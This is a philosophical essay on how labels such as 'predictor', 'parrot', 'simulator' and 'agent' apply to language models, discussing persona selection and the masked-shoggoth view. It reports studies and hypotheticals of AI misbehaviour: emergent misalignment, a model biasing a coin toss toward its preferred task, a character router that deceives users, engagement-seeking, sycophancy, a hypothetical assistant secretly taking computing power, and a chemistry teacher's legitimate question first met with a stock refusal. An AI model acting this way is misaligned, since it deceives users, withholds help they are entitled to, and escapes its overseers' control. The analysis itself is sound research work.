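The framework requires little of a level, which makes it general but also a poor substitute for the three separate notions. For example, the difference between the first two numbers supervenes on the inputs just as their sum does, but in the network with two internal units, nothing after the first step depends on that difference. An algorithm that used the difference would not describe how that network adds, even though the inputs would fix the values of all its variables. To show that a machine carries out a procedure, researchers also need the interventions that causal abstraction requires. A supervenience map is even less suited to answering Marr's question of why a system computes its function, because the answer is a reason and not a state of the system.

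Stances fit List's framework less well. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the chess program may wrongly predict that it will leave the queen alone, and that prediction is not a higher-level fact about the program. The framework could still include beliefs and goals as a level, but then each physical world would have to map to exactly one set of them. Dennett, however, thought there may be no fact about which of two good descriptions of someone's beliefs is correct. A defender of List could use vaguer descriptions that leave out whatever is unsettled, but these would still be claims about the system, whereas a stance only has to help someone predict what the system will do.

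Levels of mechanism raise a different problem, because a whole does not usually supervene on one of its components. Craver notes that a single kidney's contribution could stay the same while the regulation of the body's fluids changed. Similarly, a touch neuron may fire in exactly the same way in two worms, but only one will back away if the other's muscles are damaged. The neuron's firing therefore cannot be mapped to the worm's behaviour, so List's definition does not place the firing at a lower level than the retreat. The definition would place a complete description of the worm's parts and their surroundings at a lower level, but that description covers what realizes the retreat, which is not one component of it.

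## What kind of claim each description of language models makes

The labels "predictor", "parrot", "simulator" and "agent" each cover several claims about language models. Some are about how developers trained a model, some are about how it works inside, and some are about what to expect it to write. Someone can accept one of a label's claims and reject another.

### Four meanings of "predictor"

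People who call a language model a next-token predictor may mean any of four things.

| What "predictor" is about | The claim | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| How developers trained the network | They adjusted its weights to improve its next-token predictions | Read the training records |
| The function it computes | It turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token | Look at its inputs and outputs |
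| The problem that function solves | Its probabilities are good estimates of how human text continues | Compare them with real text |
| What output to expect | It will write whatever usually follows text like its input | Compare this expectation with what it writes |

Kelsey Piper wrote in The Argument that next-token prediction describes only the first stage. She seems to have been talking about training, while the reader who objected was talking about the function the network computes. Both can be right, because a network still gives each token a probability after developers have rewarded it for helpful answers.

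The claim about the function is weak on its own, because an untrained network with random weights also gives every token a probability. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the stronger claim that a base model works out which tokens are most likely to come next if the text so far comes from the same source as the public text on the internet.

This stronger claim is not always true of assistants. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails a plan to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, where a good predictor of ordinary text would give heads and tails about equal probability. Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the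 test, some with the tasks swapped, it strongly favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Its base model usually gave each result about 50 per cent.

The fourth meaning is a strategy for prediction, and it works better in some settings than in others. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, it treated them as part of a computer file and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem. Someone who expected a likely continuation of the text would have been less surprised by this than someone who expected a helpful assistant, though expecting an assistant usually gives better predictions in an ordinary chat.

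### Which level is "the mechanistic level"?

Lin accepts the "predictor" label but ties it to the mechanistic level, at which Lin says "current LLMs are conditional next-token predictors". Lin adds that they are trained by cross-entropy minimization, which means lowering the average penalty of −log p.

"Conditional next-token predictor" gives the function the network computes, so it belongs to Marr's computational level. If the subject is the network alone, the description is not at a level of mechanism in Craver's sense, because it names no components. The training method is part of the network's history and does not describe what the network does now.

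The phrase fits better when applied to a whole product, such as GeneGPT with its genomics databases. Each call to the network is a component of answering a user's question, so next-token prediction is one level of mechanism below answering the question.

Writing a paragraph has a similar structure, because writing each token is part of writing the paragraph. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* calls next-token prediction the "mechanistic method" that assembles sentences, which is accurate in this sense.

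### Why "just a predictor" leaves something out

The same paper compares two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The first can name baseball pitchers of the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg. Both models predict next tokens, so that fact cannot explain why their abilities differ. A defender of "just a predictor" could fairly reply that one predicts baseball text and the other baking text, but this adds information about what each network has learned, which the word "predictor" leaves out.

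The paper also argues that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when children played with it and its makers added colours and moulds to suit them. WD-40 was developed to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has hardly changed the basic product for that purpose, so the paper counts it as "just a water displacer". Language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them first to predict text and then to answer questions and give advice.

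This argument depends on whose purposes matter. By the same reasoning, an old base model such as GPT-2 remains only a predictor, even when someone skilfully uses it to answer questions. A user who takes the teleological design stance and assigns functions herself would disagree, just as she would call WD-40 a lubricant if it stopped her door squeaking.

The paper also argues from biology. Some biologists hoped to explain evolution by looking only at genes. Critics replied that genes work together in organisms, whose success or failure affects which genes survive. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which deal with the world. The paper compares tokens to genes and argues that a network has also learned how tokens fit together in sentences and paragraphs.

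The comparison is a good reason to study that larger organization, but it does not show that the network does anything other than predict tokens. The network uses what it has learned about paragraphs to choose the next token.

### What the parrot description denies

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make several claims about language models that need different kinds of evidence. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". They also say that the resulting text does not rest on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind.

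The claim that language models stitch together remembered phrases is about procedure. It fits older language models, which predicted each word from the few words before it. If "a cup of" appeared 100 times in the training text and "tea" came next 60 times, such a model could give "tea" a probability of 0.6. But if "27 + 38 =" never appeared, the model would have no count to use. The helices that GPT-J uses for addition, and the Texas features that help Claude 3.5 Haiku get from Dallas to Austin, are strong evidence that later networks do more than join remembered phrases. These networks may still join remembered phrases in other cases, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

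The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and colleagues report that language models of the time did well on some tests of understanding by exploiting accidental clues, as other researchers showed by removing them. Bender and colleagues also argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms, so the network has no access to the meanings.

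Whether this follows depends on what meaning is. According to distributional semantics, a word's meaning lies largely in which words it appears with, and a large body of text contains plenty of information about that. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* suggests that much of the debate depends on how convincing people find this theory. Two researchers could agree about every step in the network's computation from Dallas to Austin and still disagree about whether anything in the network means Texas.

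Bender and colleagues reject communicative intent partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument works only if a network cannot acquire what its data does not contain. The small network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock is a counterexample, because it developed a procedure based on angles from training data that contained only sums. Developers now also train assistants on people's reactions to their answers. Listing what the training data contained is therefore not enough to rule out that an assistant intends to communicate, though neither point shows that it does.

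In a footnote, Bender and colleagues connect communicative intent with responsibility and suggest asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Lin mentions such a case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was separately responsible. The tribunal did not need to know how the network worked. If communicative intent requires accountability, part of the parrot description is a claim about law and social practice, which none of the three schemes of levels covers.

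### Simulators and their characters

The simulator description comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, and Shanahan and colleagues develop it. Their simulator consists of a base model, a sampler and a user interface. When it runs, it produces text in which characters, or "simulacra", appear.

Shanahan and colleagues first compare a chatbot to an actor playing a part. But a chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre, because it works out its part during the conversation instead of knowing it beforehand, as an actor usually does. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it.

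Suppose that three objects still fit the chatbot's answers, and that it would name a piano with probability 0.5, a bus with probability 0.3 and a wardrobe with probability 0.2. If the user asks whether the object has an engine, a chatbot that keeps to these probabilities will answer "yes" in three runs out of ten. If it answers "no", the probability of a piano rises to about 0.71 and that of a wardrobe to about 0.29. If the user then gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot will name a piano in some replies and a wardrobe in others. A player who had settled on one object at the start would name the same object every time. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid this inconsistency by recording an object in notes hidden from the user.

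They think of the chatbot's character in the same way. Early in a conversation, many characters fit the text, and each new sentence makes some of them less likely. They want a vocabulary that helps people predict and explain a chatbot's behavior without treating it as human, and they take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and the model says France are the world champions. We can explain this by assuming that it plays the part of a well-informed person in 2018. We then take the intentional stance towards the character and something like the design stance towards the network, which we expect to keep the character consistent.

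Shanahan and colleagues also claim that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. They say that when users get a chatbot to make threats, this reveals the range of characters the network can play, not a hidden self behind them. This is a claim about the network, and the usefulness of the vocabulary does not show that it is true.

### How a character is related to the network

Craver's three questions can help us work out what sort of relation this is. The two items are a network, which runs on computer chips, and a character, who may exist only in a story. Two characters seem to be on the same level if they belong to the same story. If an assistant writes a play about a prince, and the prince tells a tale about a ghost, the ghost belongs to a story within the prince's story. The remaining question is what puts the character at a different level from the network.

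A character in a story is not part of the network that writes it, and the network is not part of the character. In Marks and colleagues' story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The network may well have parts that represent David, as an author's brain does, and their activity is a component of writing the story. But those parts are not David, because they have no career or former colleagues.

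Realization is a better answer for some of a character's properties. But the network does not realize David's ambition the way hardware realizes an algorithm, because a story can be about someone who wants a job without anyone actually wanting that job.

The Assistant is a less straightforward case. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The system only described these clothes. But if the model had agreed to a discount and the software had applied it, the customer would have paid less, so the running system would have realized the Assistant's generosity. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a chatbot can send emails and use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

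A network can also be compared to a rule, and each conversation to one run of it. In the Game of Life, a fixed rule determines which cells on a grid are on at the next step. Some starting patterns produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. The glider is not part of the rule, which also applies to grids without gliders. Likewise, a network applies the same weights to every text, and whether it writes about a pirate or a physicist depends largely on the text it receives. This would explain how a character can have goals even if the network has none, just as people have goals although the laws of physics do not.

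The comparison has two weaknesses. The rule of the Game of Life contains no information specifically about gliders, but a network's weights contain a great deal about pirates. A glider is also made of cells, while the tokens only describe the pirate.

Comparing the network to an author avoids both problems, because authors know about pirates and describe them. The comparison also helps explain mistakes. If a character says water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think that when an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the network probably doesn't know the right number. But authors have aims of their own, so the comparison can make it seem obvious that a network does too.

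The network is therefore related to the character in two steps. It produces a text, as a rule produces a run, and the text describes the character. Neither step goes from a part to a whole or from one of Marr's questions to another. Realization applies only to what the character does through the text, such as giving advice or placing an order.

### Agents, beliefs and quasi-beliefs

Someone who calls a language model an agent may be recommending a way of predicting it. They may also be claiming that the model contains states that work as beliefs and goals. Treating the model as an agent could predict its behavior well even if it contained no such states, as with Dennett's remote-controlled puppets.

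Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind close most of this gap. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this idea to a puzzle about names. If language models are like libraries or photocopiers, their words get their meaning from what people wrote. But suppose a model finds an error in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and uses the name consistently from then on. Nobody had used that name for that error before, so its reference is hard to trace to an earlier writer. The reference is easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the error, and an interpretationist can say that it did without first finding the intention inside the network.

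Goldstein and Levinstein look for more than this in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asking whether language models have internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representation, but find the evidence about action inconclusive. Dispositions matter because a model could represent many facts, as an encyclopedia does, without wanting anything. They can be hard to test for. When the facts changed, Mythos 5 changed its answers about harming people but not its actions.

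In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this is the interpretationist's test for belief, but Chalmers uses it to define a new term rather than to say what belief is. Congdon suggests, for example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

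An interpretationist and a sceptic can therefore agree about all of a model's quasi-beliefs while disagreeing about whether it has beliefs. This makes the term useful for describing behaviour and brings it close to Dennett's original definition of an intentional system. Sally, the robot who behaves just like Mary but runs a different program, has all of Mary's quasi-beliefs. So we cannot infer from a quasi-desire alone that a network contains a goal, or that frustrating it would harm anyone.

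People who accept that there is an agent of some kind still have to say what it is. Suppose one user asks a model to argue for a monarchy and another asks it to argue for a republic. If the agent is the network, it seems to hold contradictory views. Chalmers proposes that the agent is a virtual entity tied to one conversation thread, so that the two users are talking to two quasi-agents. A commenter on pauldfr's Substack newsletter makes a similar proposal and suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs that the whole model holds.

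Treating each conversation separately removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why conversations are similar. Claude politely refuses to help with weapons in thousands of separate conversations, and the common cause must lie in the weights or in the instructions they all receive.

### Kulveit's three layers

Jan Kulveit's 2024 essay "A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology" divides a chatbot into three layers. The surface layer consists of stock responses to particular words or situations, such as a standard refusal. The character layer beneath it is a fairly stable personality. The deepest layer, the predictive ground layer, is the general machinery for predicting text.

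Suppose a chemistry teacher asks a chatbot about an explosive reaction and gets a standard refusal. She explains that she wants to keep her pupils safe, and the chatbot gives a careful, friendly answer. The refusal is easiest to predict as a habit, without ascribing beliefs to the chatbot. The later answer is easier to predict if we treat the chatbot as someone who wants to be useful and now understands the situation. If the chat format broke down and the chatbot began to continue the conversation as a script, we could predict it better by asking what text usually comes next.

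Used like this, the layers resemble stances, because each suggests a different way of predicting the chatbot, and people can switch to another when one fails. Calling one layer "deeper" than another does not make them levels of mechanism, since a stock refusal is not made up of personalities. The layers might also correspond to separate parts of a network, but conversations alone cannot show this. Researchers would have to find the parts and show, for example, that they can suppress the stock refusals while leaving the rest of the character intact.

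### The persona selection model

According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users who talk to Claude are mainly talking to this character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to Linda and David, even if ascribing them to the network would be a mistake.

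The model can also be used to predict the effects of training. For each training example, developers should ask what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, a surprising result in which language models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people.

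Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose the network starts with a 90 per cent probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 9 per cent that it is careless and 1 per cent that it is malicious. Suppose also that careful programmers add a security flaw to one program in 1,000, careless programmers to one in 20, and malicious programmers to one in two. A single insecure program raises the probability of malice from 1 to 48 per cent, and a second raises it to 92 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, so the example would be weak evidence of which one the Assistant is. When researchers added such requests to the training examples, the broader misbehaviour did not appear.

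However, the same calculation predicts a merely careless Assistant if the numbers are different. Most programmers who write insecure code mean no harm, so a persona theorist could have explained that result too. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had chosen the numbers before the experiment.

So far, this is an explanation at Marr's computational level. It describes a problem, working out who would write such text, and gives a reason for the network to solve it, but doesn't specify a procedure. Marks and colleagues also report evidence about components. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this feature and less when they suppressed it. These experiments, like the stimulation and inhibition experiments neuroscientists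 use, support the claim that the network reuses its representations of characters when it writes the Assistant's lines.

### The masked shoggoth and the operating system

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe a range of views about where the assistant's goals come from. The masked shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, is at one end of this range. On this view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. It might stop playing the Assistant in unusual circumstances.

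The operating system view is at the other end. On this view, the network has no goals and only runs the simulation in which the Assistant pursues its own goals. Developers may have added simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but these are not another agent.

Both pictures put the network underneath and the Assistant character on top. They differ on whether the network has goals that could override the Assistant's, which is a disagreement about causes. If the shoggoth view is right, developers who fully understood the Assistant's character could still be badly surprised by its choices. If the operating system view is right, they would rarely be surprised, except when the network was not capable enough to play the part well.

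There are also views in between. A network might learn a simple "router" that chooses which character to play. If developers rewarded the network for keeping users talking, the router could try out characters and keep whichever one held the user's attention, even though no character wanted to prolong the conversation.

Marks and colleagues give an example in which a router deceives people without a deceitful character. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might usually play Alice but switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Users would see the same replies in both cases and ascribe the same quasi-beliefs. To tell the cases apart, researchers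 would have to look inside the network, for example by checking whether features for dishonesty become active when it denies knowing the results.

The main theoretical argument for the operating system view is that a network already has flexible machinery for simulating people with goals by the end of pretraining, and adapting it is probably easier than developing new goals from nothing. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But training can also produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters to adapt, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random weights, with no human examples. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more training after pretraining could make their model less accurate, though they did not notice this happening during 2025.

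Their experiments provide evidence against both extremes but leave several interpretations open. When Opus 4.6 completed a computer file instead of writing a poem about cats, it showed no sign of pursuing goals outside the chat format, which is evidence against a strong shoggoth view. But Sonnet 4.5 favoured "heads" even when it was continuing the user's message rather than speaking as the Assistant, so it was not a neutral simulator of ordinary text. A supporter of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, while a supporter of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network writes. A third possibility is that the network has learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.

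## Does reconciling the descriptions depend on confusing the three kinds?

The argument that reconciles "predictor", "parrot", "simulator" and "agent" works only if "level" changes its meaning along the way. Some of the four descriptions are compatible anyway, but anyone who wants to show this has to explain how those particular descriptions are related. In full, the argument runs:

1. "Predictor", "parrot", "simulator" and "agent" describe language models at different levels.
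2. Descriptions of one system at different levels do not conflict.
3. Therefore, the four descriptions do not conflict.

### Who makes the argument

Several writers support parts of this argument, but none of those discussed here defends all of it for all four labels. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares language models with people. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and according to one theory in neuroscience, their brains learn by predicting their next sensations. Yet someone doing a sum thinks about numbers, not about reproduction or her next sensation. Alexander argues that a network can likewise do sums without "thinking" about tokens, even though training shaped it to predict them.

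Most of Alexander's levels are processes that shape other processes, so they are related as causes and products, not as stances, Marr's questions, or wholes and parts. His argument doesn't require that descriptions at different levels never conflict. If a history of learning by prediction ruled out thinking, people could not think either, so this history does not justify the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor". Whether a particular network thinks remains an open question, and Alexander accepts that some differences between the algorithms of brains and networks might be important.

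Lin argues that slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "emergent agents" each capture a real feature of language models but present it as the whole. Lin puts next-token prediction at the mechanistic level and treats the models as simulators of discourse and task performance. Lin also warns against treating fluent text as evidence of beliefs or desires, so Lin is not defending the term "agent".

In *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) treat "tool", "agent" and "simulator" as metaphors that can each be useful. They think a good metaphor should include the level of abstraction at which it applies, and they expect real systems to mix the types.

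The general claim that different levels prevent conflict has a source in cognitive science. Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, explains that Marr's levels were partly meant to show how two incompatible models could both be correct. Suppose a gardener learns from experience that a fertilizer makes her tomatoes grow. In one model, she calculates the probability of each possible cause, and in another, she strengthens or weakens a mental link after each observation. These procedures differ, but both models can be correct if the probability model describes only what she should conclude and the other describes how she gets there. The conflict disappears because the probability model is no longer taken to describe her procedure. Assigning the models to different levels would not help if both were still taken to describe it.

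### If levels are stances

Suppose "level" means "stance" throughout the argument. The four labels then become ways of predicting what a model will write. If a user asks a chatbot whether a mushroom in her garden is safe to eat, we might expect:

- whatever usually follows such a question in ordinary text (predictor);
- stock phrases about mushrooms that may not fit her description (parrot);
- the advice that a cautious, well-informed character would give (simulator);
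- questions about the mushroom's gills and smell, because the chatbot wants to keep her safe (agent).

We can try all four strategies without contradicting ourselves, although at most one may predict the answer correctly. They are not four different stances, however, because the predictor and parrot strategies both resemble the design stance. Both rely on what training has fitted the network to do.

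On this reading, the argument shows only that people may use all four descriptions, not what the model is. It also treats "parrot" as just a way to predict the model's answers, which leaves out most of the term's point, because it was introduced to deny that the model refers to meaning.

This reading also leaves out the stronger meaning of "agent". *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts Dennett's view with the intentional realism of Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs and desires are internal representations that cause action. Calling a model an agent in Fodor's sense requires evidence about what is inside it. The paper warns that seemingly goal-directed text is poor evidence, because training teaches language models to imitate people.

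### If levels are Marr's questions

In Marr's framework, a description of a function and a description of a procedure are compatible only if the procedure computes the function. "Predictor" gives a function, and "parrot" can be read as a claim about procedure, so the two can be at different levels. A program that joined remembered phrases could be both a predictor and a parrot.

But this does not make "parrot" true of a particular model. Alexander describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The model kept track of how many characters the line contained, represented the number as a position on a helix, and compared numbers by rotating helices. It was therefore predicting, but not by joining remembered phrases.

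"Simulator" could describe a procedure in which the network infers who is writing and predicts what that person would write next. It would then compete with "parrot" as an explanation of any one sentence, because both would describe the network at the same Marr level.

"Agent" has no obvious place among the three questions. To put it at the computational level, we would have to specify a function, such as choosing the token most likely to lead to an outcome the model prefers. That function differs from estimating how human text continues. The two give similar results when the text comes from someone who prefers the same outcome, but they differ for an unfinished report of a coin toss, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the result that led to its preferred task. Here "agent" and "predictor of human text" are competing descriptions at the same level.

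### If levels are wholes and parts

Two descriptions are at different levels of mechanism only if one describes a component of the activity that the other describes. "Predictor" and "agent" can meet this condition. For example, when a product books a train ticket, each of the network's predictions is a component of the booking. But "predictor", "parrot" and "simulator" can all describe the same activity of the network, so they are not related as part to whole.

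A character in a text is neither part of the network nor a whole that contains it. A defender of the argument could answer that the network's representation of the character is a component. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic report some evidence for this from a 2025 study. In that study, Lu and colleagues found a pattern of activity they called the "Assistant Axis". When they pushed models away from the Assistant's end of this axis, the models seemed to forget that they were AI assistants. The same axis exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

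If this representation is a component of writing a reply, it is one level below the writing. But people who say that a language model is an agent "at a higher level" usually place the agent above the network. Also, a part that represents an agent need not be an agent itself.

The other possibility is that "the Assistant" means the whole running product, including its tools. The network's predictions are then components of what the Assistant does, but "parrot" and "simulator" still have no separate levels.

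### How the meaning changes

None of the three meanings supports the whole argument.

| Meaning of "level" | Are the four descriptions at different levels? | Can descriptions at different levels conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Only partly, because "predictor" and "parrot" both resemble the design stance | People can use both consistently, but the predictions can conflict |
| One of Marr's questions | "Predictor" and "parrot" can be, but "simulator" and "agent" have no fixed place | Yes, if the procedure does not compute the function |
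| Level of mechanism | Only where one describes a component of what another describes | Yes, if the parts could not produce what the whole does |

The argument is persuasive because people can shift between these meanings within one sentence. Suppose someone says, "It's a predictor at the mechanistic level and an agent at the behavioural level, so there's no conflict." "Mechanistic level" suggests parts and wholes, which makes the levels sound like facts about the model, while "behavioural level" suggests a way of predicting it. The claim of no conflict sounds right because people can switch freely between stances, but the speaker then treats it as a fact about what the model is.

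The mistake is easier to see in a company's accounts. If every department made a loss and the company had no other income, the company cannot have made a profit. An accountant who reported a profit could not defend the figure by saying that companies and departments are at different levels.

### A pragmatic defence

Angelou, who called Marr's scheme a leaky abstraction, avoids the problem by making no claim about what a language model really is or whether it has a mind. She takes the intentional stance towards a single conversation because this helps people predict the model and get good work from it. She thinks people often need to switch between the intentional and design stances, or mix them, to understand what a model does.

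One of her examples is sycophancy, the tendency of some models to agree with users whether or not the users are right. Described from the intentional stance, the model notices what the user thinks, infers what the user would like to hear and says it. Described from the design stance, the model agrees because training rewarded answers that users liked, even false ones.

Her other example is hallucination, as when a model cites a book that does not exist. From the intentional stance, the model resembles a person who has no good answer, has reasons not to admit this, and guesses. From the design stance, training made the network give a high probability to text that resembles its training data, and a made-up title with a plausible author and date fits well.

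In each example, both explanations can be true because one describes how the model came to behave as it does and the other describes the resulting behaviour. Angelou compares "tool" and "agent" to everyday categories that have better and worse examples. Someone can treat a model as a good example of a tool in one conversation and of an agent in another, without deciding once and for all which it is.

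This is sensible advice, but people still have to choose between the descriptions when the descriptions conflict. Suppose a user writes, "I think my business plan is excellent, but please find its flaws." A model that works out what people want and tries to please them will list the flaws, while a model that has acquired a habit of agreeing will praise the plan. Both count as sycophantic, but even someone who is happy to mix stances needs to know which kind of model she has.

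The intentional stance may also leave a model's beliefs unsettled. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with dogs. People know that dogs want food, so they can infer a dog's beliefs about unattended food from what it does. They are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. If a chatbot agrees that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, it may believe this or only want to please the user. If it can only talk, people have no other actions to compare with its words.

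The paper adds, as Dennett did, that several sets of beliefs and goals may fit equally well, with no fact about which is right. This does little harm to Angelou's approach, since any of these sets can be used to make predictions. But it means successful predictions cannot show that a model is an agent in Fodor's sense.

### One pair at a time

A more ambitious defence is to explain how each pair of descriptions is related. Four labels make six pairs, and for each we could say whether one description gives the other's procedure, describes one of its components, or is about something else. This is a good method, but it relies on the explanations to show how the descriptions are related, which the word "level" was supposed to do.

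Even if every pair is compatible, the whole set may not be. Suppose a bill for three items comes to £12, the first two cost £9, and the third costs £4. Any two of these statements can be true, but not all three. The same can happen with a chatbot whose developers rewarded it for keeping users talking:

- The network has no goals of its own.
- None of the characters it plays wants long conversations.
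- The chatbot pursues long conversations as a goal.

If a chatbot's goals must belong either to the network or to one of its characters, at least one of these statements is false. In the router example from Marks and colleagues, the statement about the network is the false one, because a simple mechanism for choosing characters pursues a goal that none of the characters has.

### Danks's dimensions and constraints

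Danks would replace levels altogether. He thinks Marr's levels force together three commitments that can vary separately:

- **Realism.** Which parts of the theory refer to something that really exists in the system?
- **Approximation.** What does the theory deliberately leave out? If it predicts that people will answer 93 to 76 + 17 and someone says 83, the theory has failed, unless it set aside moments of distraction.
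- **Optimality.** Does the theory claim that the behaviour is the best available for some task? If so, and if something pushed the system towards the best behaviour, this can explain why the behaviour occurs.

A theory at Marr's computational level usually makes weak claims about what is inside the system, leaves out a lot of detail and makes strong claims about optimality. But a theory might consist of a formula that describes people's answers accurately without explaining how or why they reach them, and such a theory fits none of Marr's levels. Another unusual combination comes from research on language models where, as Ku and colleagues explain, researchers can work out how many extra tokens a model should generate before it answers a question. This applies optimality to a procedure instead of a function.

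Danks also proposes asking whether one theory constrains another, rather than whether a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one. One theory constrains another if a fully informed person who changed her mind about the first should also change her mind about the second. A theory of how people learn causes and a theory of how they understand concepts can constrain each other if both assume that people store the same kind of causal information, even though neither theory is at a higher level. Similarly, the discovery that Claude counts characters to predict line breaks should make us less confident that it only joins remembered phrases on other tasks.

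Danks's account improves on the reconciling argument, because descriptions can support or undermine each other whatever their levels. But Danks says he has only sketched the idea of constraint, and his definition gives researchers no way to discover what a fully informed person would conclude. His three dimensions also leave out two distinctions behind much of the confusion about language models. One is between how developers trained a model and how it works now. The other is between the network, the whole product and the Assistant character. Two researchers could agree on all three dimensions and still misunderstand each other because one meant the network and the other meant the Assistant.

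### Predictor and agent

A language model can be a next-token predictor and, with suitable software around it, also work as an agent. Suppose a model controls a greenhouse heater. The software sends the model the temperature, carries out the command the model writes, and then sends the new temperature.

At 14°C, the network gives "heat" a probability of 0.95 as the first token. After "heat", it gives "on" a probability of 0.98. If the sampler follows these probabilities, the chance of the command "heat on" is:

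0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93

At 26°C, the network gives "off" a probability of 0.98 after "heat", so the chance of "heat off" is about 0.93. The next-token probabilities therefore determine the model's policy, the engineering term for how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Lin also notes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller.

This shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that the greenhouse model is an agent. A network with random weights would also have a policy, though a useless one. We would have a much better reason to ascribe a goal to the model if it closed the vents when the heater broke, and then sent a gardener a request for help when the vents jammed, because we could predict all these actions more simply from one goal than from a separate habit for each.

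*Goal Encoding in LLMs* describes a 2025 experiment on rhyming poems which shows that a network can prepare for later words while it predicts the next one. Before a model began a line, its internal activity encoded a word that could end it, such as "rabbit". When researchers suppressed this word, the model wrote a line that led to another rhyme, such as "habit". This counts against doubts that a model could plan when it produces only one token at a time, although planning one line is far from having a lasting goal.

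The reconciliation applies to "predictor" only as a description of the function that turns text into probabilities, not to the stronger claim that a model merely estimates how ordinary text would continue. Outside the chat format, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, and it changed the subject every time. A neutral predictor of such documents would have continued the list at least sometimes.

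### Masked shoggoth and operating system

The masked shoggoth and operating system views of an AI assistant cannot both be true of the same model at the same time, because the network has goals of its own on the first view and none on the second. Marks and colleagues compare the shoggoth to an actor who could have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

The operating system view and the shoggoth view conflict whichever meaning of "level" we use. As strategies for prediction, they lead us to expect different things in unusual situations. Suppose an assistant that manages a company's computers could secretly take more computing power for itself, and we know that the Assistant character would not want this. The shoggoth view still gives us reason to worry, but the operating system view does not. As claims about procedure, they are different answers to the same one of Marr's questions, which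 is how the network produces the Assistant's words.

The two views conflict most sharply over components. On the operating system view, every component that drives goal-directed behaviour belongs to the machinery for simulating characters, whereas on the shoggoth view at least one does not. In principle, researchers could suppress this machinery and see whether the network still pursued any goals, though it would be hard to do this without damaging everything else.

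Evidence about what training adds is still limited. Marks and colleagues report one comparison in which less than 1 per cent of an assistant's features were specific to the model after its later training. Such features often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Later training therefore adds something, but it is unclear whether the additions extend the Assistant or form a separate source of goals.

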